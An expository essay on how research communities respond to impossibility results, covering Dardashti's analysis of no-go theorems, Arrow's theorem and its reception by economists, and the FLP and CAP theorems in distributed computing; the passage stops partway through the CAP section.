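# How research communities receive results that rule options out

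## What is an impossibility result, and what can a research community do with one?

An impossibility result is a proof that no method can reach a stated goal under stated assumptions. Kenneth Arrow's 1951 theorem on voting is the best-known example in the social sciences. Computer scientists have proved similar theorems about networks of machines and about fairness in statistical prediction, and some AI safety researchers have argued that there are limits to how far anyone can control an AI system. Physicists use the term "no-go theorem", which usually means a theorem that rules out an approach that seemed as if it should work, according to the entry *no-go theorem* in nLab, a wiki for mathematics and physics. The wider term "limit result" covers any finding that rules an option out, including an experiment in which an approach fails.

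Impossibility results often offer no alternative to what they rule out, and researchers disagree about what such a result is worth. Brooker (2014), in *Distributed Consensus*, recalled that as an engineer at Amazon he knew the famous impossibility proofs of his field but still considered existence proofs "to be somehow more important". He changed his mind after reading a survey of the subject. Whether his earlier attitude was a mistake depends on what an impossibility proof contains, which a puzzle with dominoes can illustrate.

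A chessboard with two diagonally opposite corners removed cannot be covered exactly by dominoes that each cover two neighbouring squares. The board has 62 squares left, so covering it would take 31 dominoes. Each domino covers one black square and one white one, so 31 dominoes would cover 31 of each. But opposite corners have the same colour, so removing them leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. We can therefore rule out every arrangement without trying any.

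The goal here is to cover the 62 squares exactly. The assumptions are that the two missing squares are opposite corners, that dominoes may not overlap or hang over the edge, and that they stay whole, which is so obvious that few people would write it down. The framework is the setting for the question, a grid of cells and pairs of neighbouring cells that leaves out physical details such as wood and friction. The colours are a device of the proof rather than part of the goal or assumptions, and an unpainted board is just as impossible to cover. But the choice of device can greatly affect the length of a proof. In 1964 the computer scientist John McCarthy wrote the puzzle out in formal logic as a test for theorem-proving programs. In that form, resolution, a standard method of automated proof, needs exponentially long proofs, while the colouring argument takes a few lines.

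Changing one assumption can change the answer. If the missing squares are one white and one black, the dominoes always fit, wherever those squares are. A closed loop can run through all 64 squares, moving from neighbour to neighbour, so the colours alternate along it. Removing one square of each colour cuts the loop into two stretches, each with an even number of squares, and dominoes laid end to end fill both. The board can also be covered with the two white corners missing if one domino is sawn in half. The loop gives a way to cover everything except one white corner and some black square. Removing the domino on the other white corner then leaves 30 dominoes in place and two black squares uncovered, which the two halves fill.

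Each of these is a relaxation, which weakens one assumption or the goal enough to make the goal achievable. The impossibility proof doesn't provide either construction, but it shows that the obstacle is a surplus of two squares of one colour, which gives a good idea of where to cut.

### Dardashti's analysis

The philosopher of science Radin Dardashti took the same kind of inventory for physics. Dardashti (2021), in *No-Go Theorems*, separates five elements:

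- G, the goal.
- P, the physical assumptions that enter the derivation.
- M, the mathematical structure that represents those assumptions, together with the methods of proof.
- F, the framework, which may be pure mathematics, a particular theory or a model.
- B, background assumptions: things physicists already accept, which play no part in the derivation but which nobody wants to contradict.

A no-go result exists when some consequence of P, expressed in M and within F, contradicts either G or B. Dardashti writes this as

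⟨P, M, F ↯ G, B⟩ ⇒ ¬G ∨ ¬P ∨ ¬B ∨ ¬F ∨ ¬M

where the lightning bolt marks the contradiction, ¬ means "not" and ∨ means "or". In words: these assumptions, in this mathematics and this framework, clash with the goal or with something else we accept, so at least one of the five has to go. He intends the right-hand side as a list of directions for work and not as strict logic, because a change to one element usually forces changes in others. The background assumptions are there for cases in which the goal turns out to be reachable at an unacceptable price. The sawn domino solves the puzzle, but not if the set belongs to a friend who wants it back.

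People most often give up the goal, and Dardashti thinks this is usually premature. The goal looks like the weakest element because nobody has reached it yet, but the other elements are not all settled science. Some physical assumptions, such as the conservation of energy, have strong evidence behind them, while theorists adopt others only because the derivation needs them. A strong assumption may also split into two weaker ones, only one of which has to be dropped. The framework is mostly a matter of convenience. Experiments can show that a mathematical structure is too poor to describe what happens, but they cannot show that any one structure is the only one that would work. In the physics case he follows most closely, physicists eventually dropped an assumption that nobody had listed, like the assumption that the dominoes stay whole.

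The contradiction does not determine which element to drop, so two researchers who trust different elements can reasonably draw different conclusions from the same proof. Their reasons for wanting the goal matter too. Someone who wants it for a practical calculation can settle for a substitute that would be useless to someone who wants to know what the world is made of. Dardashti therefore advises reading no-go theorems, at first, as "go theorems", or lists of places to look. If every way around the theorem leads to a new contradiction or to consequences that nobody can accept, the case against the goal grows stronger. Until researchers have explored those alternatives, such theorems are, in his words, "unreliable tools in stopping research programmes".

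This seems right but incomplete, because much depends on how long "at first" lasts. Dardashti does not say how many failed detours are enough, and detours take years of work.

The advice also fits some theorems better than others. Freeborn, Gilton and Mitsch (2023), in *Haag as a How-To Theorem*, distinguish a "what-not" reading, which treats a theorem mainly as an obstacle, from a "how-to" reading, which treats it mainly as a guide to building something. They compare a theorem's assumptions to the dials of a combination lock. The theorem shows that one setting fails to open the lock, and how much that matters depends on which dials can turn. They think Arrow's assumptions are easy to change, while physicists treat those of Bell's theorem, which excludes a class of theories underlying quantum mechanics, as nearly fixed. This contrast also depends on the question being asked. Cuffaro (2015),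 in *Reconsidering No-Go Theorems from a Practical Perspective*, argues that some striking theorems of this kind have no force when the question is whether engineers can build a classical device that reproduces the quantum statistics.

Freeborn and his co-authors distinguish the technical goal in a theorem from the purpose someone had in mind, a distinction that Dardashti's list leaves implicit. For example, a person who only wants to keep dust off the damaged chessboard can use a cloth. In the mid-1990s, the US Forest Service had to plan land use in part of the Shoshone National Forest with the agreement of an oil company, local industries and government bodies. A theorem might rule out any decision procedure with certain formal virtues, but the Forest Service needed a plan that the parties would regard as fair enough not to challenge.

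### Kinds of limit result, and how certain each can be

A correct proof establishes that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, and no experiment can undo that. People may doubt whether a proof is correct, or, if a computer has checked it, whether the statement checked is the one intended. Bill Gasarch discusses this second risk in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, a blog about the theory of computing. Usually, though, the doubt is about how well the assumptions fit the world. "No proof is ever better than its assumptions," writes the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder. Her *At the Frontier of Knowledge* (2010) concludes that no theorem can make us certain that something is impossible in nature, because nobody can finally verify that a mathematical description of nature is the true one. That is correct, but it applies to every claim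 about nature, so it does not help anyone rank limit results. It is more useful to ask how closely a particular electorate, network or AI system matches the assumptions of a particular theorem.

A conditional result carries a further risk because it holds only if some unproved conjecture is true. This is the case for many hardness results, which show that a task needs an impractical amount of computing time, at least in the worst case. In October 2026, two of the conjectures behind such results had opposite outcomes.

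The exponential time hypothesis says that, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) time on formulas with n variables. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a logical formula built from three-variable clauses can be made true. Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that OpenAI found an algorithm that runs in time 2^(O(n log log n / √log n)), up to a polynomial factor. That exponent grows more slowly than cn for every positive c, so the hypothesis is false. Anthropic published its own refutation, and a month later Cook (2026) pointed readers to a simpler one in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

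Researchers had used the hypothesis to derive many other limits. For example, if the hypothesis held, the obvious method of trying every group of k points would be close to the best possible way to find k points in a network that all link to one another. That argument no longer works. As Fortnow notes, its conclusion may still be true, but it is an open question again.

The other conjecture was the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, finding even a slightly better approximation than the standard technique gives is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in the class NP. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) describes the proof that OpenAI released on 6 October, which turned everything theorists had derived from the conjecture into theorems. These theorems still rule out fast algorithms only if P differs from NP, which remains unproved. A careful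 reader of a conditional result therefore wants to know which conjecture it depends on and how much independent evidence supports that conjecture.

Experiments that rule out an approach are even less certain, and for a different reason. If a safety technique fails on three language models, the finding covers only those models, the tasks in the test and the version of the technique that the experimenters tried. A better version might succeed. The finding becomes stronger when other groups repeat it with better versions, and stronger still when someone explains why the technique fails, since the explanation may cover untested cases. The weakest reason to rule out an approach is that nobody has made it work. Hossenfelder argues that a long run of failure never shows a fundamental barrier, because researchers may not have found the missing piece yet. Gasarch asks whether ten years of failed attempts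 by AI would show that known techniques cannot solve a mathematical problem, and answers "probably not", because the machines will not have tried every connection between the parts of mathematics and their owners may lose interest.

An impossibility result can be certain but narrow. In August 2026 three cryptographers examined a proposed quantum algorithm for lattice problems, the kind of problem on which newer encryption standards rely. *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026) explains that they proved the algorithm itself cannot work, beyond finding a gap in its author's proof. After an early step, the algorithm has thrown away most of the information it would need, so no repair to the analysis can save it. This is about as firm as a limit result gets, but it excludes only one algorithm. "Barrier" results are broader because they show that a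 whole family of techniques cannot settle a given question. Experts can also use them to test new claims. When the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz first read the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, one of her complaints, which Aaronson quotes, was that it drew on earlier work without discussing why that work was usable despite known impossibility results.

### Five receptions and the evidence for each

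A research community can neglect an impossibility result, deny that it is relevant, read too much into it, study what becomes possible when its conditions are relaxed, or use it to build something. These responses overlap, and different parts of a field often respond differently at the same time.

Neglect means carrying on as before, like the person who keeps rearranging 31 dominoes on the chessboard. In research, it appears as a series of papers or products that pursue the excluded goal without mentioning the result. This silence is ambiguous, because the people behind the work may not have heard of the theorem, or may have quietly settled for a weaker goal under the old name. Testimony is better evidence where it exists. Brooker, for example, says that he knew the theorems and ranked them low anyway.

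Some researchers deny that an impossibility result is relevant, usually arguing that one of its assumptions fails in the case at hand. This response is the easiest to document because people publish it. One physicist wrote in 1969 that the theorems in Dardashti's main case had no physical relevance, and a colleague published a rebuttal two years later. Such a denial can be sound, as it is for Cuffaro's engineers. Federico Laudisa's *Against the No-Go Philosophy of Quantum Mechanics* (2013) objects more broadly to the continuing search for ever stricter negative results, which he suspects of postponing the harder job of specifying what quantum theory is about.

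Over-reading a result means taking it to exclude more than it does, for instance that no board with two squares missing can ever be covered. One sign is a missing assumption in a textbook or popular summary, which a reader can find by comparing its wording with the theorem. A more harmful sign is a project that its leaders stopped because of a theorem that did not apply to it. Hossenfelder points out that if everyone abandons a question because they wrongly believe progress is impossible, progress does become impossible. Readers can make the opposite error with a refutation, taking it to allow more than it does. Fortnow says that the new algorithm for 3-SAT gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, so it does not show that hard problems in general have become easier.

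Some researchers respond by dropping the assumptions one at a time and recording what becomes possible. For the chessboard with two squares missing, this means working out that dominoes can cover it exactly when the missing squares differ in colour. Variant theorems, and surveys that organise them, are evidence of this response, which can still leave practice unchanged. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), one such survey, recommends searching for impossibility theorems even where nobody knows whether the final problem has a solution, because they narrow the space in which to look for one.

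Construction goes further and produces a working method. The method is a constructive follow-up if it uses a relaxation that the limit result exposed, and a constructive alternative if it is presented with the limit result as a replacement for what the result rules out. The best evidence that the theorem influenced a design is a change in the design, together with a document from the time in which the designers give the theorem as their reason. Without the document, it is hard to rule out that they would have made the same choice anyway.

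None of these is a fault in itself. Neglecting or denying a result amounts to discounting it only if the result is given less weight than its evidence warrants, and judging that requires re-examining the assumptions, the conjecture or the experiment.

Citation counts are a poor guide to what a community did with an impossibility result. A citation counts the same whether it reflects agreement, dispute, misstatement or politeness. Researchers can also construct a way round a result without citing it. Dardashti found that the papers that got round a 1967 theorem in the early 1970s did not mention it, because the physicists were working on other problems. And a researcher who drops a project after reading a theorem generally writes no paper about it, so a result's largest effect may leave no citations. Finding out what a community did requires the slower work of reading the sentences around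 the citations, comparing designs from before and after the result, and asking people what they stopped doing and why.

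## How did economists receive Arrow's theorem?

Economists have been arguing about Arrow's theorem since 1951, and between them they have neglected it, denied its relevance, read too much into it, relaxed its conditions and built on it. Arrow asked whether any rule could turn individual rankings of some options into a single ranking for society. The options might be candidates, tax policies or distributions of income. Earlier writers, including the Marquis de Condorcet in the eighteenth century, had compared particular voting rules. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains, Arrow worked from the opposite direction: he wrote down what a rule ought to do and asked which rules do it. These are his conditions, in the form that became standard after the second edition of his book in 1963:

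- Unrestricted preferences: the rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- Pareto: if everyone prefers x to y, society ranks x above y.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: how society ranks x against y depends only on how individuals rank x against y.
- No dictator: there is nobody whose strict preferences always become society's.

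Arrow proved that with three or more options, and any finite number of people above one, no rule meets all five conditions.

Majority voting fails because it can produce a cycle. Suppose one voter ranks three options A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. The first and third voters prefer A to B, so A beats B by two votes to one. B beats C and C beats A by the same margin. Whichever option the group picks, a majority prefers another.

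A points system never cycles, but it violates independence. Suppose two voters rank four options A, B, C, D, and a third ranks them B, A, C, D. With three points for first place, two for second and one for third, A scores 8 and B scores 7. If the third voter moves A to the bottom of her list, A drops to 6 and B wins with 7, although all three voters still rank A and B against each other as they did before.

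### How the conditions force a dictator

A short proof of Arrow's theorem, close to the one in Denis (2017), *The Austrians and the Arrow Impossibility Theorem*, examines which groups can impose their preferences on society. A group can impose x over y if society ranks x above y whenever all its members prefer x and everyone else prefers y.

A group that can impose its preference on one pair of options can do so on every pair. Suppose the group can impose x over y, and add a third option, z. Let the members rank the options x, y, z, and let all the outsiders put y at the top, with x and z below it in any order. Society ranks x above y because the group can impose that, and y above z because everyone agrees. Since society's preferences form an ordering, x must also be above z. But the outsiders were free to rank x and z either way, and under independence only people's rankings of x and z affect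 how society ranks those two. So the group gets x over z whatever anyone else wants. Repeating the argument with other options extends this result to every pair.

By the Pareto condition, the whole population has this power. Any group of two or more people that has it contains a smaller group that also has it. Suppose such a group is divided into two camps, red and blue. The reds rank the options x, y, z, the blues rank them z, x, y, and everyone outside the group ranks them y, z, x. These are the three rankings from the voting cycle. The reds and blues all prefer x to y, so society does too. If society also ranks z above y, the blues have prevailed against everyone else, so they can prevail on every pair. If it doesn't, it ranks y at least as high as z, and therefore x above z, which only the reds prefer. Either way, one camp has all the group's power. Because the population is finite, repeating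 the division eventually leaves one person, the dictator.

This proof relies heavily on independence, which turns one victory under one set of rankings into a general power.

### Welfare economists deny that the theorem concerns them

In 1938 Abram Bergson introduced a function that assigns a level of social welfare to each distribution of goods and work, and Paul Samuelson made it famous in 1947. Arrow argued that his theorem applied to it, writing that "we cannot construct a Bergson social welfare function" that meets his conditions. Mongin points out in *Is There Progress in Normative Economics?* that Arrow defended his conditions as generally reasonable but didn't show that Bergson had ever accepted them. The welfare economists focused their replies on this gap in his argument.

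The first objection came from Ian Little, in a review article with the same title as Arrow's book, *Social Choice and Individual Values* (Little 1952). He argued that if people's tastes change, we may expect a new social ordering, but it need not resemble the old one in any particular way. He concluded that the theorem had no relevance to traditional welfare economics. His objection does not affect the proof. It amounts to rejecting independence, the condition that ties the social ordering under one set of tastes to the ordering under another, though Little did not put it that way. For the next twenty-five years, the two sides argued mostly about whether welfare economics considers one set of tastes or many.

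Bergson replied in 1954 that a welfare economist advises a person, such as an official or a citizen, and that the ordering in question is that person's own. One person having consistent preferences is not puzzling. Mongin answers that the adviser's work includes helping the client form an ordering that respects other people's preferences, which brings Arrow's problem back. That seems right, but it doesn't restore the theorem's full force, because a client with a view about fairness may have good reason to reject Arrow's independence condition.

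Buchanan (1954), in *Social Choice, Democracy, and Free Markets*, rejected the goal of a consistent social ranking. In his view only individuals have preferences, so there is no reason to expect a society to rank options consistently, or to worry when it doesn't. *The Calculus of Consent*, written with Gordon Tullock in 1962, repeats the point in the chapter *Individual Rationality in Social Choice*, which says that group rationality makes sense only to those who regard society as a kind of organism. Buchanan even counted cycles as a merit of majority rule, because shifting majorities prevent any one majority from ruling permanently. His objection leaves Arrow's proof intact but gives up the social ordering condition, which turned out to have fairly serious drawbacks. Allan Gibbard showed in 1969 that if society's strict preferences must still be consistent but its ties need not be, Arrow's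 other conditions produce an oligarchy, a group that gets its way when its members agree and in which each member can veto any change. Giving up social rankings altogether avoids that result too, but then the order in which a committee takes its votes may determine the outcome.

Tullock (1967), in *The General Irrelevance of the General Impossibility Theorem*, modelled a large electorate choosing a point on a plane, such as the sizes of two budgets. He argued that majority cycles would occur only among points near the centre that hardly differ, so the theorem, though true, would seldom matter. Whether he was right depends on the model. In 1976 Richard McKelvey proved that in such settings, when no point can defeat all the others, a chairman who controls the agenda can usually lead a majority from any point to any other. Later models suggest that outcomes do stay near the centre if nobody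 is steering the agenda. Tullock may have had second thoughts, since he calls Condorcet's paradox "serious" in *Problems of Voting*.

### Samuelson against Arrow

Samuelson kept up the dispute longest. Herrade Igersheim's history, *The Death of Welfare Economics*, traces the quarrel over more than fifty years and finds that it is almost unknown among economists today. Samuelson argued in 1967 that a Bergson function needs only the one set of preferences that people actually have, whereas Arrow's conditions compare many sets. He readily accepted that the theorem applied to politics, as a contribution to what he called "mathematical politics".

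Social choice theorists answered this objection in 1976, when Murray Kemp and Yew-Kwang Ng, and independently Robert Parks, proved versions of the theorem for a single set of preferences. They replaced independence with neutrality, which requires society to rank x against y as it ranks z against w whenever every individual does. Samuelson replied with an example about dividing 100 chocolates between two people. Suppose one person has all the chocolates and society prefers to give one of them to the other. This favors the second person over the first, so neutrality requires society to favor her in every such conflict, and the best distribution gives her all 100.

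This is a very good argument against neutrality, but most social choice theorists thought that Samuelson had lost the debate. They held that a Bergson function must either compare one person's utility with another's or follow a dictator. In 2002 Mongin agreed and accused Samuelson of "a blunt logical mistake", but he later changed his mind. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2005), in *The news of the death of welfare economics is greatly exaggerated*, reviewed the controversy and concluded that Samuelson was right about the main point, though he had argued for it badly.

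Their evidence is a function that does what the theorists thought impossible. For each person, it takes the fraction of all the available goods that she would like exactly as much as her present share, and it scores the distribution by the lowest of these fractions. If Ann regards her share as equal to 40 per cent of everything and Bob regards his as equal to 30 per cent, the distribution scores 30. A distribution whose shares they regard as equal to 35 and 50 per cent scores 35, so it ranks higher. The method treats everyone alike and always produces a ranking. It uses only what each person would swap for what, not how happy anyone is. It violates independence, because the comparison of two distributions depends on how people feel about fractions of the total, which are "irrelevant" alternatives.

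So Samuelson's denial was sound, but for a reason he did not state clearly until 1987. Before then he had praised Arrow's independence condition as reasonable while condemning neutrality, a closely related condition. Arrow conceded in 1983 that Bergson functions exist. By then economists in general had drawn the opposite lesson, and Fleurbaey and Mongin date the "official death" of welfare economics to 1976–79. Hardly anyone had noticed when two theorists, David Mayston and Elisha Pazner, published much of the answer in the 1970s.

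### Larger conclusions about democracy and markets

Other readers thought the theorem proved more than it does, sometimes because they left out its conditions. *The Solution to Arrow's Problem* quotes the economist James Tobin, who wrote in 1990 that "there is no way to aggregate individual preferences into social rankings" and that Arrow had proved it. In fact, there are many ways to do this, including the points system above. In *Quotation of the Day…*, a post on the economics blog Cafe Hayek, DBx (2017) credits Arrow with proving that there is no such thing as the will of the people.

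The political scientist William Riker gave a much more careful argument for a similar conclusion in *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982). Different voting methods can pick different winners from the same preferences, and Arrow's theorem implies that no method is beyond criticism. Politicians can also vote strategically, control the agenda or introduce a new issue to split a majority, and observers often cannot tell when they have done so. Riker inferred that election results do not clearly express what the people want. He still thought democracy was worth having because elections let voters remove their rulers.

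The theorem alone does not establish this conclusion. It implies that every rule breaks one of the conditions for some combination of preferences, but not how often such combinations arise. Riker knew this, and supplied historical cases in which he believed majorities had cycled, several of them from the American disputes over slavery. Gerry Mackie reexamined these cases in *Democracy Defended* (2003) and argued that almost every cycle reported in the literature came from a mistaken reconstruction of what people preferred. He also disputed the conditions, including independence. Neither man could observe people's full rankings, because ballots and roll calls record only some preferences, so Mackie's work is better evidence that nobody has shown cycles to be common than that they are rare. That is enough to undermine Riker's argument, which required cycles to be common, even if hidden.

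In 1986, Jules Coleman and John Ferejohn pointed out a problem with Riker's defence of elections. If results are too arbitrary to reveal what voters want, it is hard to see why elections would reliably remove the rulers voters dislike.

Some economists have used the theorem to argue for markets. In *Hayek, Arrow, and the Problems of Democratic Decision-Making*, Boettke and Leeson reason that market socialism, in which the state would run an economy using prices, needs either a stable social welfare function or democratic decisions about resources. They argue that Arrow showed neither can be coherent, whereas an ordinary market needs no social welfare function. Denis objects that Arrow explicitly included markets. Arrow treated voting and markets as two ways of combining individual tastes, which his proof does not distinguish, and wrote that "the market mechanism does not create a rational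 social choice".

Boettke and Leeson could answer that failing to produce a social ranking is a fault only in a system that needs one. That is reasonable as a point about markets, but a planner doesn't need a ranking that satisfies all of Arrow's conditions either, and could use the lowest-fraction method described above. Showing a difference between the two systems requires a separate argument, such as one about the knowledge a planner would need.

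### What becomes possible when a condition goes

In 1948, three years before Arrow's book, Duncan Black published one way round the theorem, which requires voters' preferences to be single-peaked. Grofman, in *Some notes on voting schemes and the will of the majority*, defines this as meaning that the options can be arranged in a line so that each voter's liking for them rises to a peak and then falls, or only rises or only falls. Tax rates are a natural example, since a voter who wants 20 per cent will probably prefer 25 to 30. With an odd number of voters, the median voter's favourite then beats every other option. Against any lower option, it wins the votes of the median voter and everyone with a higher favourite, who together form a majority. The same reasoning applies to higher options.

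The three voters in the cycle do not have single-peaked preferences. Each option comes last for one of them, so whichever option is in the middle of the line, one voter likes it less than both its neighbours. Changing the third voter's ranking from C, A, B to C, B, A removes the cycle, and B wins.

Black gave up unrestricted preferences. Restricting preferences in his way suits some political questions but helps little when people are dividing something up. Suppose three selfish people are sharing 100 pounds and decide by majority vote. The split (60, 40, 0) loses to (0, 60, 40), which loses to (40, 0, 60), which loses to (60, 40, 0). Le Breton and Weymark, in *Arrovian Social Choice Theory on Economic Domains*, survey work on whether Arrow's conditions become consistent under the preferences economists usually assume. Mongin reads that literature as showing that they mostly do not.

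Starting in 1970, Amartya Sen relaxed Arrow's framework by letting the rule use more information. Arrow's rule uses only rankings, because Arrow thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. Suppose instead that we can measure everyone's welfare on a common scale. The people below have the same rankings as the voters in the cycle.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 9 | 8 | 1 |
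| Person 2 | 2 | 9 | 3 |
| Person 3 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Total | 16 | 21 | 10 |
| Lowest | 2 | 4 | 1 |

Ranking the options by total welfare gives B, A, C, and so does ranking them by the welfare of the worst-off person. Neither method can produce a cycle, because each ranks the options by a single number. Neither has a dictator, and each compares two options using only people's welfare under those two.

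The common scale is essential. If each person's numbers meant something only for that person, we could multiply the first person's by ten without changing any fact. The totals would then be 97, 93 and 19, and A would move into first place. A rule is no use if its answer depends on an arbitrary choice of units. Sen proved that the impossibility remains if we measure how strongly each person feels but don't compare those strengths between people. People do seem to make rough comparisons of this kind, such as judging that a meal matters more to someone who is starving than to someone who has just eaten, though critics may doubt that anyone can make them.

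Arrow came to think that his own framework was too strict. In 1967 he wrote that "the austerity imposed by this condition" (independence) went further than desirable, because information about other options might help to compare people's circumstances.

### Strategic voting and the design of rules

If the voter who moved A from second place to last still likes A second best, she has made her favourite win by lying. Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved that almost every voting rule has this weakness. Their result covers any rule that picks a single winner without using chance, accepts all possible rankings, and can elect any of at least three candidates. If no voter can ever gain by misreporting her ranking under such a rule, the rule is a dictatorship. Gibbard derived his proof from Arrow's theorem, and Mongin credits the result with opening up a new area of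 work.

Part of that area is mechanism design, the study of rules that work well even though people pursue their own interests. The theorem gives designers a list of things to change. One is the range of preferences. If preferences are single-peaked, voters can report their favourite tax rates and adopt the median. A voter who wants less than the median can shift it only by reporting something above it, which moves the result further from what she wants. Designers can also use money. In a sealed-bid auction where the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, nobody gains by bidding anything other than what the object is worth to them. Third, designers can require only that the rule give good results when each voter responds sensibly to what the others do.

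Gibbard and Satterthwaite deserve only part of the credit for this. William Vickrey analysed that auction in 1961, and Leonid Hurwicz was already writing about incentives in the design of institutions before 1973. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem explained why the successful designs all needed some special feature, so later designers knew not to look for a rule without one.

Computer scientists responded by asking how hard it would be for voters to work out how to manipulate an election. In 1989 John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick accepted that manipulation was always possible in principle, but described a voting rule that makes it easy to find the winner and NP-hard for a voter to find a successful lie. Their paper helped to start computational social choice, which studies voting and fair division with the tools of computer science. But the rule gave less protection than it seemed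 to, because NP-hardness concerns only the worst case. In 2008 Ehud Friedgut, Gil Kalai and Noam Nisan undermined this defence with another limit result, showing that for a broad class of rules with three candidates, a random lie by a random voter has a non-negligible chance of succeeding.

### What the theorem started and what it stopped

Arrow's theorem founded a field and set the agenda for later theorists. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, most social choice theorists have moved on from the early pessimistic readings, and Arrow's axiomatic method may now have more influence than his impossibility result. They typically prove positive theorems, which identify conditions that only one rule satisfies. Kenneth May published an early example in 1952, showing that with two options, majority voting is the only rule that treats all voters alike, treats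 both options alike, always gives an answer, and breaks a tie when one voter shifts towards an option.

Economists did not discount the theorem for lacking a constructive alternative. If anything, they neglected Black's positive result, which came first. *Public Choice*, Buchanan's history of the subject, recalls that Black received little early attention in Britain or elsewhere. This is only one case, though, and besides the negative theorem, Arrow provided a framework that anyone could use to pose further questions.

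The theorem also helped to close a line of research in welfare economics, though the proof did not justify closing it. But the loss was probably smaller than declarations of the field's death suggest. Public economics, which studies taxes and government spending, took over much of the practical work. The Bergson function had never guided a policy, as Fleurbaey and Mongin admit, because its inventors declined to specify its shape. Economists lost perhaps twenty or thirty years in which more of them might have tried to specify it, as Pazner had begun to do and later theorists of fair allocation did.

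The new field did not replace the old one in economists' training either. *Whose values?* (Cherrier and Fleury, 2014) describes collective decision as "conspicuously absent from most economics curricula today".

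## How did distributed-systems researchers and engineers receive the CAP theorem?

Software engineers gave the CAP theorem a much warmer welcome than welfare economists gave Arrow's. They were using it before anyone had proved it, usually in a simplified form that is misleading. The theorem concerns distributed systems, which are groups of computers that work together by sending messages, such as the machines behind an online shop. The shop keeps copies of its data on several machines so that it can survive the loss of one. CAP stands for consistency, availability and partition tolerance, and in the popular version a designer can have any two of them. The exact version dates from 2002, when Gilbert and Lynch, in *Brewer’s Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services*, defined the terms as follows:

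- Consistency: all operations behave as if a single machine had carried them out one at a time. A read that begins after a write has finished returns the value written, or a later one. The technical name for this is linearizability.
- Availability: every request that reaches a working machine eventually gets a response.
- Partition tolerance: the system keeps its other guarantees even if the network loses any number of messages. In a partition, the network splits into groups of machines that cannot reach one another.

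The theorem states that no system can guarantee consistency, availability and partition tolerance together, even if it stores only one value. Suppose machines in London and Sydney both hold the value 0, and the network loses every message between them. A client writes 1 in London. Availability requires London to eventually confirm the write, although it has received no message from Sydney. Another client then reads the value in Sydney, which must also respond. Sydney has received no message from London, so it must respond as it would if nobody had written anything, and return 0. But consistency requires it to return 1, because the write finished before the read began.

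How much this rules out depends on whether the machines have clocks. Without clocks or any limit on delays, the machine in Sydney cannot tell a lost message from a slow one. Since it has to answer eventually, it will sometimes return an old value when the update from London was only late. A system that always answers therefore cannot guarantee consistency even when the network loses no messages. If the machines can measure time and know the maximum delay, the machine in Sydney can wait until a reply is overdue and risk returning an old value only then. Along with their proof of the theorem, Gilbert and Lynch described an algorithm that does this, using one central machine to order the writes. It provides a weaker guarantee: once no message has been lost for a set time, reads reflect everything written before that period.

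### The earlier theorem on agreement

Distributed-systems researchers had already encountered an impossibility result before CAP. In 1985 Michael Fischer, Nancy Lynch and Michael Paterson published a theorem about consensus, in which every machine starts with a value and all must settle on one of those values. Databases need consensus to make their copies apply updates in the same order. The theorem, known as FLP, assumes that the network delivers every message, though perhaps very late, and that at most one machine crashes. Even so, no deterministic algorithm can guarantee that the machines never disagree and always reach a decision.

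A situation is open if the machines could still settle on either 0 or 1. At least one starting situation must be open. If none were, we could go from all zeros to all ones by changing one machine's value at a time, and somewhere two neighbouring situations would lead to different decisions. But if the machine whose value differs crashes before sending anything, the others have the same information in both situations, so they must decide the same way in both, which is a contradiction.

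The rest of the proof shows that an unlucky order of message deliveries can postpone the decision forever. Otherwise, at some point the decision would depend on what one particular machine did next. The other machines cannot wait for it, because it may have crashed. But if they decide without it, it may turn out to have been slow, and to have already taken the step that leads to the opposite decision. So any algorithm that never gives contradictory answers can run forever in some cases, even if no machine crashes.

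In their 2012 review, *Perspectives on the CAP Theorem*, Gilbert and Lynch recall that researchers almost immediately began looking for the conditions under which consensus is possible. Cynthia Dwork, Lynch and Larry Stockmeyer changed the timing assumption to partial synchrony, in which the network may behave erratically for a while but eventually delivers messages promptly for long enough to reach consensus. Consensus is then possible if fewer than half the machines crash. Paxos, Leslie Lamport's widely used algorithm, requires a majority to approve each decision. Any two majorities share a machine, which prevents contradictory decisions. The algorithm may stall while the network is erratic, but it never gives a wrong answer.

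In 1983, the year the FLP result first appeared at a conference, Michael Ben-Or gave up determinism instead. In his algorithm, machines that see no clear majority flip coins and try again. The algorithm could still run forever, but the probability of that is zero. In the 1990s Tushar Chandra and Sam Toueg added failure detectors, components that report which machines seem to have crashed and may be wrong for a time. With Vassos Hadzilacos, they showed that the weakest detector sufficient for consensus eventually names the same working machine as leader to every machine. Most practical consensus systems now elect a leader.

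Other researchers weakened the goal by letting the machines settle on up to k different values. This version of the problem is solvable exactly when at most k − 1 machines can crash. Some of the papers that proved this won the Gödel Prize in 2004.

Researchers varied the CAP theorem's assumptions one by one, and engineers ended up with a clear design principle: a system should never give a wrong answer, and it should make progress whenever the network allows. This is very close to the response Dardashti recommends for no-go theorems.

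### How CAP became a slogan

CAP had a more practical origin, as an argument for systems that Eric Brewer had already built. In the mid-1990s Brewer, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the search company Inktomi, was building search engines and web caches with his colleagues. Their customers needed an answer more than they needed the latest one. In 1997 the group contrasted the strict guarantees of traditional databases, known as ACID, with a looser approach they called BASE, for "basically available, soft state, eventually consistent". Eventual consistency means that copies of the data may differ for a while but converge once updates stop. Brewer later recalled that database people loved ACID and disliked the argument, and that he proposed CAP to justify considering a wider range of designs.

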